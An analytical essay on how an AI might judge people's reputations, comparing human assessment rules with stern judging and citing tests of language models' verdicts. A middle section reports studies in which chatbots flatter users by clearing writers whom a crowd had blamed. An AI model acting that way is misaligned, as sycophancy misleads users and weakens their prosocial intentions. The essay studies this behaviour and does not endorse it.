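Some students looked up the other person's record first. When that record was bad, they usually still checked what the recipient had done, but what they found had no significant effect on their decision. Okada and colleagues call this "selective inattention" and connect it with staying. Only 254 of the 6,232 decisions they analysed were of this kind, so the evidence for inattention is weaker than the evidence that students cared about refusals. If the finding is right, a donor like Bob would get credit for helping someone like Alice only from people who heard about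 the help before they heard about Alice.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict may come from how much work the players had to do. Participants in the 2001 experiment had to play the game and keep track of more information, while Tateishi and Imada's participants only had to read and judge. Tateishi and Imada suggest that the extra load may have kept the earlier players from using second-order information, but they did not test the idea. The drop from 30 to 10 per cent in the Dutch experiment fits their suggestion, since a small price discouraged most potential users.

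Effort and price cannot explain everything. In 2005, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels also showed second-order information to people playing for money. According to Tateishi and Imada's summary, those players did use it and helped most often when they had it.

People can also be more willing to reward someone they judge less favorably. Tateishi and Imada asked participants whether they would give money to each donor if they met him in the game. Participants were more willing to give to donors who had refused a good recipient than to donors who had refused a bad one, although they had rated those who refused a good recipient much lower. The researchers have no clear explanation, but they speculate that participants disliked recipients who had given in all five earlier rounds, because very generous people can attract resentment. The choice was hypothetical, so participants might choose differently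 with real money.

An AI that reads a description of Bob and Alice is more like someone reading a scenario than someone playing a game. It has both facts and can use them without extra effort or payment, so the scenario studies better measure how people would judge with the same information. The games better show what people do when they are busy or have to pay to find out more.

All the measurements of the full good-bad-good-neutral pattern come from Japan. Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that the pattern may partly reflect Japanese culture, and they call for samples from elsewhere, especially Western countries. The Dutch experiment supports part of the pattern, because players excused people who refused to help the selfish and showed little sign of stern judging. But they excused the refusers by helping them, which is closer to simple standing's "good" than to "neutral".

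Cultures may also differ in how they respond to generosity. Tateishi and Imada cite a 2020 study by Kawamura and Kusumi, in which people in Japan judged extreme altruism more unfavourably than people in the United States did. Helping someone who never helps others may strike some people as extreme, so people in different countries could judge Bob differently for covering Alice's shift even if they agree about ordinary helping.

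### What counts as the majority

A developer might still decide that an AI should judge as most people do, but that instruction is incomplete even with perfect data. Suppose 100 people in Bob's town, including ten of his colleagues, hear that he refused to cover Alice's shift. Each can call the refusal good (+1), neutral (0) or very bad (−2). The numbers below are invented.

| Verdict on Bob | Score | Whole town | Ten colleagues |
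|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +1 | 33 | 7 |
| Neutral | 0 | 40 | 2 |
| Very bad | −2 | 27 | 1 |

The most common answer in the town is neutral, though no answer has the support of more than half the town. Among the 60 people who take a side, 33 think well of Bob and 27 think badly of him, so a vote between good and bad would come out good. The mean is (33 − 54)/100, or −0.21, which is slightly bad because his critics feel more strongly than his supporters.

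The AI could instead tell the user roughly how opinion is divided, without choosing between the three answers. A user could learn a good deal from that, but a moderation system that has to keep or remove a post still needs a single verdict.

The choice of summary matters less for the scores that Yamamoto and colleagues collected in 2020. Those scores have a single peak near the midpoint, so the median and the most common answer are close together. The choice matters much more if a population contains distinct groups, as the Dutch players' different strategies suggest.

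Following the majority's judgment of each act can also produce a rule that few people hold. Suppose that 40 per cent of a population use image scoring, 40 per cent use stern judging and 20 per cent use simple standing. The 60 per cent who use image scoring or simple standing approve of helping a bad recipient. The 60 per cent who use stern judging or simple standing approve of refusing to help one. An AI that followed the majority on each act would therefore apply simple standing, which 80 per cent of the population do not use.

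The pattern in the 2020 study has a similar limitation. Yamamoto and colleagues derived good-bad-good-neutral from the ratings of each scene separately, so it combines the typical answers to four questions. The share of participants who gave all four answers could be considerably smaller than the share who gave any one of them.

What people approve of may also differ from what they do. If 70 of the 100 townspeople would have refused Alice themselves, an AI that learned its rule from behaviour would treat Bob's refusal as normal, although only 33 of the 100 call it good. The majority rule of assessment is defined by people's judgements, so a developer who trains a system on records of whom people helped would not be measuring it.

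The verdict on Bob also depends on whose judgements the AI counts. Seven of his ten colleagues think well of him for refusing, and their mean score is +0.5, while the town's is below zero. The colleagues may know more about Alice, or they may resent her for the shifts they had to cover. Neither would settle whether they or the town have the authority to set the rule. If the user asks only whether Bob was right, the AI cannot tell from the question which group's verdict the user wants.

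## The rules language models apply

If a user tells a chatbot that Bob refused to cover Alice's shift, the verdict depends heavily on the model. In tests by Pires and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku approved of about 14 per cent of refusals to help a bad recipient, while Llama 3.3 70B approved of about 83 per cent. The models disagreed far less about good recipients. Most models also approved of helping a bad recipient, as most people do, and only one came close to stern judging.

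### Extracting a rule

Pires and colleagues built their prompts by combining five versions of the text, 16 first names and nine contexts. The names, half male and half female, come from four regions of the world. In some contexts the recipient has an unspecified problem, and in others the recipient needs money or food. Some contexts state that the donor would lose something by helping and that the recipient would gain more. The 16 names make 240 ordered pairs of donor and recipient. With two acts and two reputations, that gives 5 × 240 × 9 × 2 × 2 = 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each of the four situations in an assessment rule.

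The researchers scored "good" as 1, "bad" as 0, and "neutral", which went against the instructions, as 0.5. A model's average score for each situation is its probability of assigning a good reputation. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. A probability of 0.5 therefore means that the model approved of the donor in about half of the descriptions, rather than that it was undecided about each one.

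Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to give a verdict, especially when the donor had refused to help or the description left out the costs and benefits. The averages exclude these answers. Declining to judge a refusal is arguably closer to people's neutral rating than a verdict of "good" or "bad", so the averages may understate how much these two models resemble people.

### Agreement about good recipients only

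The table shows how often eight of the 21 models approved of the donor, in per cent.

| Model | Good recipient, donor helps | Good recipient, donor refuses | Bad recipient, donor helps | Bad recipient, donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 0 | 96 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 3 | 99 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 15 | 100 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 100 | 69 |
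| Gemma 2 27B | 96 | 0 | 46 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 2 | 27 | 83 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 85 | 100 | 84 |

All 21 models usually approved when someone helped a recipient with a good reputation. Twenty of them approved at most 25 per cent of the time when someone refused to help such a recipient. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which approved of almost everything.

Fifteen of the 21 models approved of helping a bad recipient at least 95 per cent of the time. They differed widely on refusing, and most fell between image scoring, which condemns every refusal, and simple standing, which excuses refusing a bad recipient. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image scoring with shunning. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 had no consistent rule for bad recipients. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model near stern judging, which condemns helping a bad recipient, but it still approved of such help about a quarter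 of the time.

In most model families, larger and later versions were closer to simple standing. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved of 31 per cent of refusals to help a bad recipient, and GPT-4o approved of 69 per cent. But approval of refusing a good recipient also rose, from 3 to 20 per cent, so part of the change was that GPT-4o was more lenient towards refusals in general. In the population model, GPT-4o's rule sustains little cooperation because it sometimes excuses people who refuse good recipients.

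A model's family is also a poor predictor of its rule. Llama 2 13B fell between image scoring and simple standing, Llama 3.1 8B between image scoring and shunning, and Llama 3.3 70B near stern judging. The two Claude models in the table differ by 48 percentage points on refusing a bad recipient. Pires and colleagues conclude that similar training methods and goals do not guarantee similar rules.

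### Names and contexts

None of the standard assessment rules takes a person's sex or origin into account, but nearly all the models did. Changing the gender or region suggested by the names shifted the average probability of approval by up to almost 10 per cent. On average, the models were more likely to approve when a woman refused a man than when a man refused a woman. The effect of region was larger when the two names came from different parts of the world.

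Context mattered more than names. The models were almost 40 per cent less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient when the request was concrete and the description gave the costs and benefits than when both were vague. This may be reasonable, since one of the concrete requests was for money to eat, and many people would judge refusing that more harshly than refusing to help with an unnamed problem. A developer could defend this difference, but nobody could defend the effect of names.

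Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small gave fairly consistent verdicts when names and contexts changed. The verdicts of Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B varied much more, so the only model whose rule was close to stern judging applied that rule inconsistently.

### Giving a model the goal instead of the rule

A developer who wanted more cooperation might tell a model so. Pires and colleagues tried this on four models, adding a sentence that said the model's opinion could affect whether others help in future and that "our goal is to maximize cooperation". The table shows how often, in per cent, each model approved of donors facing a bad recipient before and after they added the sentence.

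| Model | Donor helps, default | Donor helps, with goal | Donor refuses, default | Donor refuses, with goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62 | 87 | 70 | 44 |
| Phi-4 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 | 83 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 21 | 15 |

Under stern judging, approval of helping would be near 0 per cent and approval of refusing near 100. Six of the eight figures moved away from this, towards image scoring, and the other two stayed at 100 per cent approval of helping.

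Stern judging is a less obvious way to encourage help than rewarding everyone who helps and blaming everyone who refuses. The argument for it is that free riders can eventually spread if people keep a good reputation while helping those who never help. A model that has to judge Bob in one word has no room to work through that argument in its answer, and nothing in the added sentence suggests it.

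The added sentence also does not specify whether everyone shares the same opinion of each person or how often people make mistakes, which a theorist would need to know to choose a rule. When observers form their own opinions, image scoring does better than stern judging in the population model, so the shift towards image scoring was not necessarily an error. But the language models had no information about whether observers formed their own opinions. If a developer gives a language model only the goal, its choice of rule depends on what it associates with cooperation.

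The other three instructions had less uniform effects:

- One asked the model to consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone assigned opinions by the same reasoning. This is close to the question that the evolutionary models answer, but it moved Gemini 1.5 Pro towards shunning, the least cooperative of the four standard rules when reputations are public. Llama 3.1 8B began to condemn nearly everyone, and its approval of helping a good recipient fell from 85 to 2 per cent.
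- Another asked the model to consider what it would have done in the donor's place. Phi-4's approval of refusing a bad recipient rose from 53 to 84 per cent, close to simple standing. Llama 3.1 8B instead became harsher towards people who helped.
- The last asked whether the opinion clearly rewarded cooperative behaviour and discouraged the opposite. All four models became less willing to approve of refusing a bad recipient. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval fell from 70 to 30 per cent.

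Qwen 2.5 7B changed little under any of the instructions. The researchers used one wording for each instruction and did not state an assessment rule outright, so these results don't show whether the models would follow stern judging if the prompt described it.

### Newer models in a three-player game

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* comes closer to testing a stated rule and uses newer models. Between September and December 2025, the researchers asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge a player who could accept a personal loss to help produce an outcome shared by three people. The prompts gave all three players' reputations and labelled the two actions "X" and "Y", because words such as "cooperate" might suggest the answer. Each model judged every combination of action and reputations 50 times.

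The basic prompt included an instruction to consider how the action treated people of different standing. Even so, both models applied a rule close to image scoring, mostly approving of contributing and disapproving of refusing, whatever the reputations of the other players.

The researchers then tried two prompts with added background. One summarized what the leading eight have in common, including their approval of justified defection, and offered this as "non-binding inspiration". The other described the aim of sustaining cooperation and deterring free riders, and added that withholding help from people of bad standing could be acceptable.

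With either addition, the models approved less of helping people of bad standing and more of refusing them. The change was largest when both of the other players were bad. Under the theory, a good player in this game should refuse even if only one of the other two is bad, but the models approved of that refusal in only a minority of cases. The results were similar when the researchers used the words "cooperate" and "defect".

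Their reluctance is understandable. Suppose that Bob, Alice and a reliable colleague have to stay late to count the stock. If Bob goes home because Alice is a shirker, he also lets down the reliable colleague, whereas in the original story refusing Alice hurts nobody else. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* treats the models' leniency as a weakness because it would let free riders spread, but it is a weakness only if stopping free riders matters more than sparing the innocent player.

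The second background prompt and the sentence that Pires and colleagues added both gave cooperation as the aim, but they moved models in opposite directions. The background prompt also included an explanation that a refusal could be a legitimate sanction, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The models and the games differed too, so only a test that varied the explanation alone could show whether it does.

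### Which target the models approach

If "neutral" is written as a probability of 0.5, the human pattern of good, bad, good, neutral becomes (1, 0, 1, 0.5). Gemma 2 9B, with scores of (1.00, 0.03, 0.99, 0.50), and Phi-4, with (1.00, 0.03, 1.00, 0.53), almost matched this pattern. Ten of the 21 models approved of helping a bad recipient at least 95 per cent of the time and of refusing one between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. By this measure, the older models were much closer to the majority rule of assessment than to stern judging, although nobody had trained them to match it.

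The model resembles people less closely in individual cases. In the experiments in Japan, individual people gave ratings near the middle of the scale. Gemma 2 9B had to choose between "good" and "bad", and called about half of the refusals good and half bad. A user who asked about Bob would get one of those two verdicts, whereas the typical person would have given neither. Nobody has given people the same forced choice, and they might also split evenly or might lean one way.

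The prompts also did not mention the donor's own record, which affected people's verdicts in the 2025 experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues. A model that matches the average human verdict on a stranger might still judge Bob differently than his colleagues would if the prompt included the fact that he had always worked hard.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also agreed with people about helping a bad recipient, but they judged refusing to help one more harshly than people did. This breaks the trend towards simple standing in the earlier tests, although the change of game may explain it. The 21 models in the larger study date from 2023 to early 2025, and there appears to be no published test of this kind on a model released in 2026. Because versions differ so much, the older results are weak evidence about the models people use now.

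Chatbots also don't normally give one-word verdicts. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents post messages about one another's behaviour in five graded tones. Binary reputations did not fully reproduce the messages' effect on cooperation. The experiment measured how the agents acted, so it doesn't reveal their assessment rules, but it suggests that reducing an opinion of Bob to "good" or "bad" loses information that others would use.

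### Crowd verdicts as a yardstick

Researchers already grade models against the judgements of a crowd, although they rarely describe this as choosing an assessment rule. Their usual source is "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users comment with a verdict and vote on the comments.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the forum to study whether models flatter their users. It took 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the writer and 2,000 whose top comment did not, and treated that comment as a "proxy for ground truth". In one post, the writer had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins. The top comment blamed the writer for not taking the rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up. On average, eight models cleared 42 per cent of the writers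 whom the top comment had blamed, with rates ranging from 18 to 65 per cent.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, repeated the comparison with 11 models and found that the models cleared the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 such posts. The researchers also ran an experiment on users in which the reply that agreed with the crowd's verdict served as the non-sycophantic one.

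These figures are evidence of flattery only if the crowd's verdict is the right standard. A model might clear a writer to please him, or because it applies a different rule from the crowd. The 2,000 posts in the later study cannot be used to separate these explanations, because the crowd had blamed every writer and a model could disagree only by being more lenient. The earlier study's balanced set is more useful because it includes writers the crowd had cleared. A model applying a different rule might blame some of them, while one trying to please writers would have no reason to.

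A model might flatter Bob by applying a kinder rule when he describes the refusal himself than when a colleague describes it. It would then be applying neither the majority's rule nor the one that sustains most cooperation, since both give Bob the same reputation whoever asks. Tests like those by Pires and colleagues don't detect this flattery because they ask models about two other people, whereas the forum's writers ask about themselves.

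According to the later of the two studies, its human answers, which came from Reddit and professional advice columnists, probably reflect prevailing American norms. The study is explicitly not meant to define how a model should behave. The top comment is also only one popular answer, and it doesn't show how many people disagreed with it.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) draws on 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, with 684,360 replies, and records the level of agreement on each post, from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. A developer could use such data to train a model to report that opinion on Bob was divided, instead of always giving only the majority view.

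The forum's labels limit what any of these measures can show about a case like Bob's. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) has models choose among all five labels: the writer is to blame, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post leaves out too much to tell. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* uses only the first two, which made up 98.6 per cent of the verdicts it collected. All the labels concern blame, and none distinguishes a writer who did well from one who merely did nothing wrong.

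If the people in the Japanese experiments had used these labels, they would have blamed a donor who refused a good recipient and cleared donors who helped either kind of recipient. Bob's refusal, which they rated as neither good nor bad, would probably have counted as not his fault. Their ratings would then have changed from good, bad, good, neutral to good, bad, good, good, which is simple standing. A developer who trained a model on such verdicts could wrongly believe that it had learned the majority's rule, when it would give Bob credit for a refusal that most people only excuse.

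## The argument for judging by the cooperation-maximizing rule

The case for having an AI judge by the rule that sustains most cooperation has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The assessment rule that people use affects how much they help one another.
2. Many people will adopt an AI's verdicts on others.
3. More cooperation is better than less.
4. The majority rule of assessment sustains less cooperation than the best available rule.
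5. An AI should therefore apply the best available rule.

If the argument works and stern judging is the best available rule, an AI should tell the colleague who overheard Bob that Bob was wrong to cover Alice's shift, even though most people would think well of Bob for it. Pires and colleagues come close to this argument when they call for developers to carefully align language models' rules "in order to preserve human cooperation", but they do not recommend that models adopt stern judging.

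### Assessment rules and cooperation

When everyone in the models judges by the same rule and shares the resulting opinions, the cooperation index ranges from 0.24 under shunning to 0.96 under stern judging.

Glynatsi and colleagues calculated that stern judging and simple standing withstand every other way of acting above the same threshold. The ratio of help's benefit to its cost, *b*/*c*, must exceed 1/((1 − 2*μ*)(1 − *ε*)), where *μ* is the share of assessments that are wrong and *ε* is the share of attempts to help that fail. With both errors at 0.01, help has to be worth only 3 per cent more than it costs. They suggest that stern judging still does better than simple standing in simulations because players who depart from it lose more on average.

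Evidence from real people is narrower. Players in the Dutch experiment considered whom others had refused to help, so opinions of this kind affect individual decisions. The prediction that a whole town would help more after switching rules comes from the models, and it depends on people copying whoever earns more.

### Uptake of an AI's verdicts

AI systems can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions further than any group of humans did. They moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues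 and had three weeks' notice.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

These experiments tested whether an AI instructed to persuade people could influence their decisions about a policy or a charity. They did not measure whether people adopt an AI's opinion of another person. Someone who asks a chatbot about Bob may be more receptive because he invited its opinion. But unlike the chatbot, he also knows Bob and Alice.

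A short verdict may also persuade less than a long conversation. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made far more factual claims. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it became less persuasive and did no better than coached debaters, though it still moved opinions by almost 10 points.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

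Under stern judging, Bob's reputation lasts only until he next helps or refuses someone, which could be a few days. If his colleagues consult the AI each time, its verdicts don't have to influence them for months, so the fading matters less. But if they are supposed to learn stern judging from the AI and apply it themselves, the fading is a serious problem.

The experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues on flattery came closer to Bob's case. They gave users replies about the users' own conflicts, and found that flattering replies made them less inclined to act for others' benefit. An AI's verdict can therefore influence what people intend to do. But the verdicts in the experiment were about the users' own conduct, and the argument is about whether an AI's verdict changes what people think of someone else. No study found so far measures that, so the second premise is plausible but untested.

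### One AI as the source of a shared opinion

Widespread use of one AI could also help stern judging in a way that ordinary persuasion would not. The rule needs everyone to share one opinion of each person, and *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* points out that this happens naturally when a central authority makes all the assessments. Sasaki and colleagues compare their model to a single media source that tells the same story to all its followers. If everyone in the restaurant asked the same chatbot about Bob, its answers might likewise give them a shared opinion of him.

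But people who consult the same chatbot may still form different opinions, even if it applies the same rule for all of them, because it normally learns what sort of colleague Alice is from the person asking. If one cook describes her as a shirker and another as reliable, a chatbot that uses stern judging should tell the first that Bob was right to refuse her and the second that he was wrong.

To supply a shared opinion, the AI would need a common record of everyone's reputation. Pacheco and colleagues mention electronic databases of sellers' reputations in online trade. An AI attached to such a database would fit the theory much better than a chatbot that gets one side of a story in a private conversation. This premise is therefore best supported for platforms that already rate their members. Even there, an AI needs accurate information about each encounter, and different platforms may use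 different models.

### Cooperation, welfare and justice

If welfare is the players' total payoff, more cooperation always means more welfare in the donation game, because each act of help adds *b* − *c*. With *b* at 5 and *c* at 1, an index of 0.75 gives an average gain of 3.00 per encounter and an index of 0.96 gives 3.84.

The third premise is true in the game because theorists designed the game that way. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, study a much wider range of games, but they too include only those in which mutual cooperation is best for the players as a group. None of these games includes outsiders whom the players' cooperation might harm.

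A cartel does have such outsiders, namely its customers. Suppose that ten shops agree not to undercut one another. A shop that keeps its price high gives up 1 in extra sales and saves a rival 5, but customers lose 6, so each act of cooperation causes a net loss of 2. Raising the index from 0.75 to 0.96 would increase the average loss per encounter from 1.50 to 1.92. If an AI judged shops by their loyalty to the cartel, the rule that sustained the most cooperation would therefore do the most harm.

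Loyalty within a hostile group raises a different problem, because the verdict depends on whose opinion of the recipient the AI adopts. Suppose several waiters bully a newcomer, and one of them asks Carla for a false alibi, which she refuses to give. The other bullies think well of him, so if the AI takes their opinion as his reputation, Carla has refused to help a good recipient. She then gets a bad reputation under all four standard rules and under the typical human judgement.

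If the AI instead gives the bully the bad reputation he has among everyone else, Carla earns a good reputation under stern judging for refusing him. People in the Japanese experiments would typically rate such a refusal as neutral. Stern judging is arguably fairer to Carla, who took a risk by refusing. The example therefore counts against valuing cooperation for its own sake, but not against stern judging when the recipient deserves his bad reputation.

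Stern judging is harder to defend when someone shows mercy. Suppose Alice asks for the night off because her mother is ill, and Bob covers for her despite her bad record. Most people would probably call this kind, but under stern judging he loses his good reputation.

Condemning people who help someone with a bad reputation stops unconditional helpers from replacing discriminators, who refuse to give such help. The two differ only in this respect, so, as Peña and colleagues explain, observers have to treat such help as a moral failure, whatever the motive.

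If everyone else is a discriminator, *b* is 5 and *c* is 1, the punishment cancels the whole benefit of Bob's favour. Bob loses 1 by helping Alice and she gains 5, a net gain of 4. He then has a bad name until his next turn as a donor, and on average one person refuses to help him in the meantime. Bob loses 5 from that refusal and the other person saves 1, a net loss of 4. Any benefit to the group from punishing him has to come later, from keeping up the number of people willing to refuse free riders.

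The people whom Bob must not help may also have done nothing wrong. In a population where everyone is a discriminator and judges by stern judging, nobody intends to do anything that would give them a bad reputation. The 2 per cent who have a bad reputation either failed to help by accident or were misjudged by an observer. Observers in the model cannot distinguish these people from free riders. A person who knows that Alice missed her shifts because she was ill can tell that she isn't a free rider, and so can an AI if the user tells it about the illness.

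Judging people justly therefore requires distinctions that a rule with only two reputations cannot make. Under stern judging, Bob gets the same bad reputation for covering a shirker's shift as for abandoning a reliable colleague, though people in the restaurant experiment rated the first act far higher. Sasaki and colleagues compare the problem to the dispute over how much discretion judges should have, and say their results suggest a limit to how strictly rules should be applied.

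A developer could repair the third premise by replacing "more cooperation" with "more cooperation that benefits people overall and treats them fairly". The revised premise is much easier to accept. But the cooperation index measures only how often people help, so a high score for stern judging would no longer be enough to support the conclusion.

### The human pattern and L1

The fourth premise is less obvious than it seems when the choice is between stern judging and image scoring, because people's judgements are much closer to a successful rule than that comparison suggests. Yamamoto and colleagues observe that, as a way of assessing people, the pattern of good, bad, good, neutral is consistent with L1 (standing, a different rule from simple standing). L1 did best of the leading eight when Murase and Hilbe divided their populations into groups.

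The match depends on reading "neutral" as "reputation unchanged". The table compares the verdicts on donors who meet a bad recipient. It includes L2 (consistent standing), another of the leading eight.

| Rule | Good donor helps | Good donor refuses | Bad donor helps | Bad donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pattern, with neutral as unchanged | Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| L1 | Good | Good | Good | Bad |
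| L2 | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | Bad | Good |

The earlier calculation for a population of discriminators with public assessment also works for the human pattern. As before, *r* is the share of people with a good name, and both error rates are 0.01. A donor who meets a good recipient means to help and gets a good name with probability 0.9802. A donor who meets a bad recipient refuses. If he was good, he stays good with probability 0.99. If he was bad, he becomes good only through an assessment error, with probability 0.01. Once reputations have settled,

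*r* = 0.9802*r* + (1 − *r*) × [0.99*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*)]

which simplifies to

0.98*r*² − 0.9502*r* − 0.01 = 0.

The positive solution is *r* = 0.980, and the same calculation gives about 0.98 under stern judging. Discriminators therefore help in about 97 per cent of encounters under either rule.

The result does not depend much on the details. If observers never make mistakes when they withhold judgement, *r* is 0.9802. If "neutral" means that a refusal earns a good reputation half the time, *r* is 0.5/(1 − 0.9802 + 0.5), or about 0.96. So people who discriminate and judge as humans do would help one another almost as often as people who use stern judging.

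The human pattern also gives discriminators an advantage when free riders are common. Discriminators and free riders both refuse every bad recipient, so the verdict on helping a bad recipient never affects either of them. In a population of only these two types, the human pattern therefore works just like staying. Sasaki and colleagues found that even a very small number of discriminators can take over under staying. When help is worth five times what the helper gives up and both error rates are 0.01, discriminators need about 21 per cent of the population before they start to spread under stern judging. Under the human pattern they need about 0.3 per cent, or about 2.5 per cent if observers also make mistakes when they leave a reputation unchanged.

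Under this rule, as under staying, free riders cannot improve their reputations by refusing to help one another. If half of a population never helps and the other half discriminates, the free riders have a good reputation only 1 or 2 per cent of the time, compared with about 34 per cent under stern judging.

### What the calculation leaves out

The figure of 0.98 is for a population in which everyone is already a discriminator, so it does not show what happens when other strategies compete. Under the human pattern, as under simple standing, people who always help keep as good a reputation as discriminators do. They can therefore become common by chance and give free riders an opportunity to spread.

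The size of the gap depends on what "neutral" means. If a refusal earns a good name half the time, the human pattern lies between image scoring and simple standing, where Pires and colleagues report an index of roughly 0.5 to 0.75. That is far below stern judging's 0.96, so the fourth premise is true on this reading. But the 2025 experiment in Japan supports the reading in which Bob's reputation does not change. The model of Pires and colleagues cannot represent that reading, because it leaves out the donor's previous reputation. Since the human pattern exposes free riders better than simple standing does, its index may well be above 0.75, but only a full calculation could confirm this.

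L1 also has its own rule for how to act. A donor with a bad name makes amends by helping everyone, including recipients with a bad name, whom an ordinary discriminator would refuse. When *r* is 0.98, two people with bad names meet in only about 4 of every 10,000 encounters, so this difference barely changes the amount of help. But it does affect stability, because under L1 a donor with a bad name can regain a good one by helping another person with a bad name. He gives up 1 and gains nearly 5, so donors who make amends will do better than ordinary discriminators. The experiments that revealed the human pattern asked people how they judged Bob, but not what they would do in his place if they had a bad name themselves.

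Yamamoto and colleagues leave open whether the human pattern is stable. Its match with L1 does not show that it is, because real participants changed their opinions gradually, whereas under L1 a donor with a bad reputation becomes good at once by helping someone. Murase, Kim and Baek (2022), in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, searched more than thirty billion possible norms with good, neutral and bad reputations and identified all those that sustain cooperation and resist other ways of acting. Researchers could check the gradual human pattern against these results.

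Some evidence suggests that L1 itself would hold up under less ideal conditions. Podder, Righi and Takács (2021), in *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, found that the leading eight withstand selfish players in most scenarios even when information spreads only locally. But L1 has a weakness in some games other than the donation game. Peña and colleagues tested 1,048,576 combinations of an assessment rule and a way of acting, and found that in stag hunts, where each player does best to match the other's choice, people who always help can invade a population that uses L1.

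Suppose a banquet succeeds only if two cooks both stay late. One has a bad reputation and stays to make amends. The other has a good reputation and goes home, as L1 allows, so he misses a success worth more to him than the free evening. A cook who always stays late shares in the success and keeps her good reputation, so she earns more than he does and others copy her.

This does little damage in a stag hunt, because free riders cannot profit there from people who always help. It becomes dangerous if the same people also play donation games, where free riders can profit from them. But in some snowdrift games, where the best response to a partner who does nothing is to do the job yourself, players who make amends can invade stern judging. Of the leading eight, only L2 remained stable in every type of game that Peña and colleagues considered, as long as errors were very rare.

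Under both L2 and stern judging, Bob loses a good name by covering Alice's shift. If his name is already bad, covering the shift restores it under L2 but not under stern judging. The "best available rule" in the argument's conclusion therefore depends on which games people play, even if we ignore how opinions spread.

### How much of the conflict survives

The majority rule and the cooperation-maximizing rule differ much less than their labels suggest, though the argument treats them as rivals. They give the same verdicts when the recipient has a good reputation. If Alice shirks and Bob refuses to cover for her, stern judging, the cooperation-maximizing rule, gives Bob a good reputation, while most people leave his reputation unchanged. If his reputation was already good, it stays good under both rules, so he can refuse without harming it. The rules differ over his refusal only if his reputation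 was bad, and in that case the majority rule guards better against free riders.

The serious disagreement is about people with a good name who help someone with a bad one. Most people approve, but under stern judging they should not. Such cases are rare in a population of discriminators, where only about 2 per cent of recipients have a bad name. They would be more common in a restaurant with many shirkers.

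Condemning Bob for covering the shift serves a purpose in the models, and the calculation for discriminators alone cannot show that a group could do without it. But the benefit depends on people sharing opinions. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) finds that when people judge reputations privately, cooperation lasts if observers approve of helping a bad recipient and is hard to sustain if they condemn it, as they do in Bob's case. A chatbot in private conversations is closer to that situation than to a central register of reputations.

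The conclusion therefore does not follow in Bob's case. To justify blaming him, a developer would need evidence that users adopt such verdicts, that they share opinions of one another, and that the added cooperation outweighs the harm to people who show mercy. The argument is stronger for a platform with a shared record and a known free-rider problem, where most acts of help affect only the two people involved. Even there, a higher index would not by itself entitle the developer to impose the rule on people who reject it.

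## How the best rule changes with the model's assumptions

Stern judging reaches a cooperation index of 0.96 in a model where everyone shares one opinion of each person, a single act decides a reputation, and people meet in pairs. Theorists have varied each assumption, and this often changes how the rules rank. Stern judging does worst when people can disagree about one another.

### How one mistake spreads

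Two cooks who use stern judging and disagree about Alice will also disagree about Bob, whether or not he covers her shift. Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, point out that stern judging has no way to repair such a disagreement. Under simple standing, both cooks think well of Bob if he covers the shift. Under image scoring, they agree about Bob either way, because Alice's reputation doesn't affect his.

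A short calculation shows how far disagreement spreads under stern judging. Suppose that the two cooks see everything that happens and disagree about a share *d* of their colleagues. Let *e* be the probability that exactly one of them misjudges a given act. If each misjudges 1 per cent of acts, *e* is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02. Such an error turns agreement into disagreement and disagreement into agreement. Once everyone has acted again, the cooks therefore disagree about a share

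*d* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *d*) × *e*

of their colleagues. This equals *d* only when *d* is 0.5, however small *e* is. Starting from complete agreement, the cooks disagree about a quarter of their colleagues after about 17 rounds, and eventually about half. They would agree just as often if they tossed coins.

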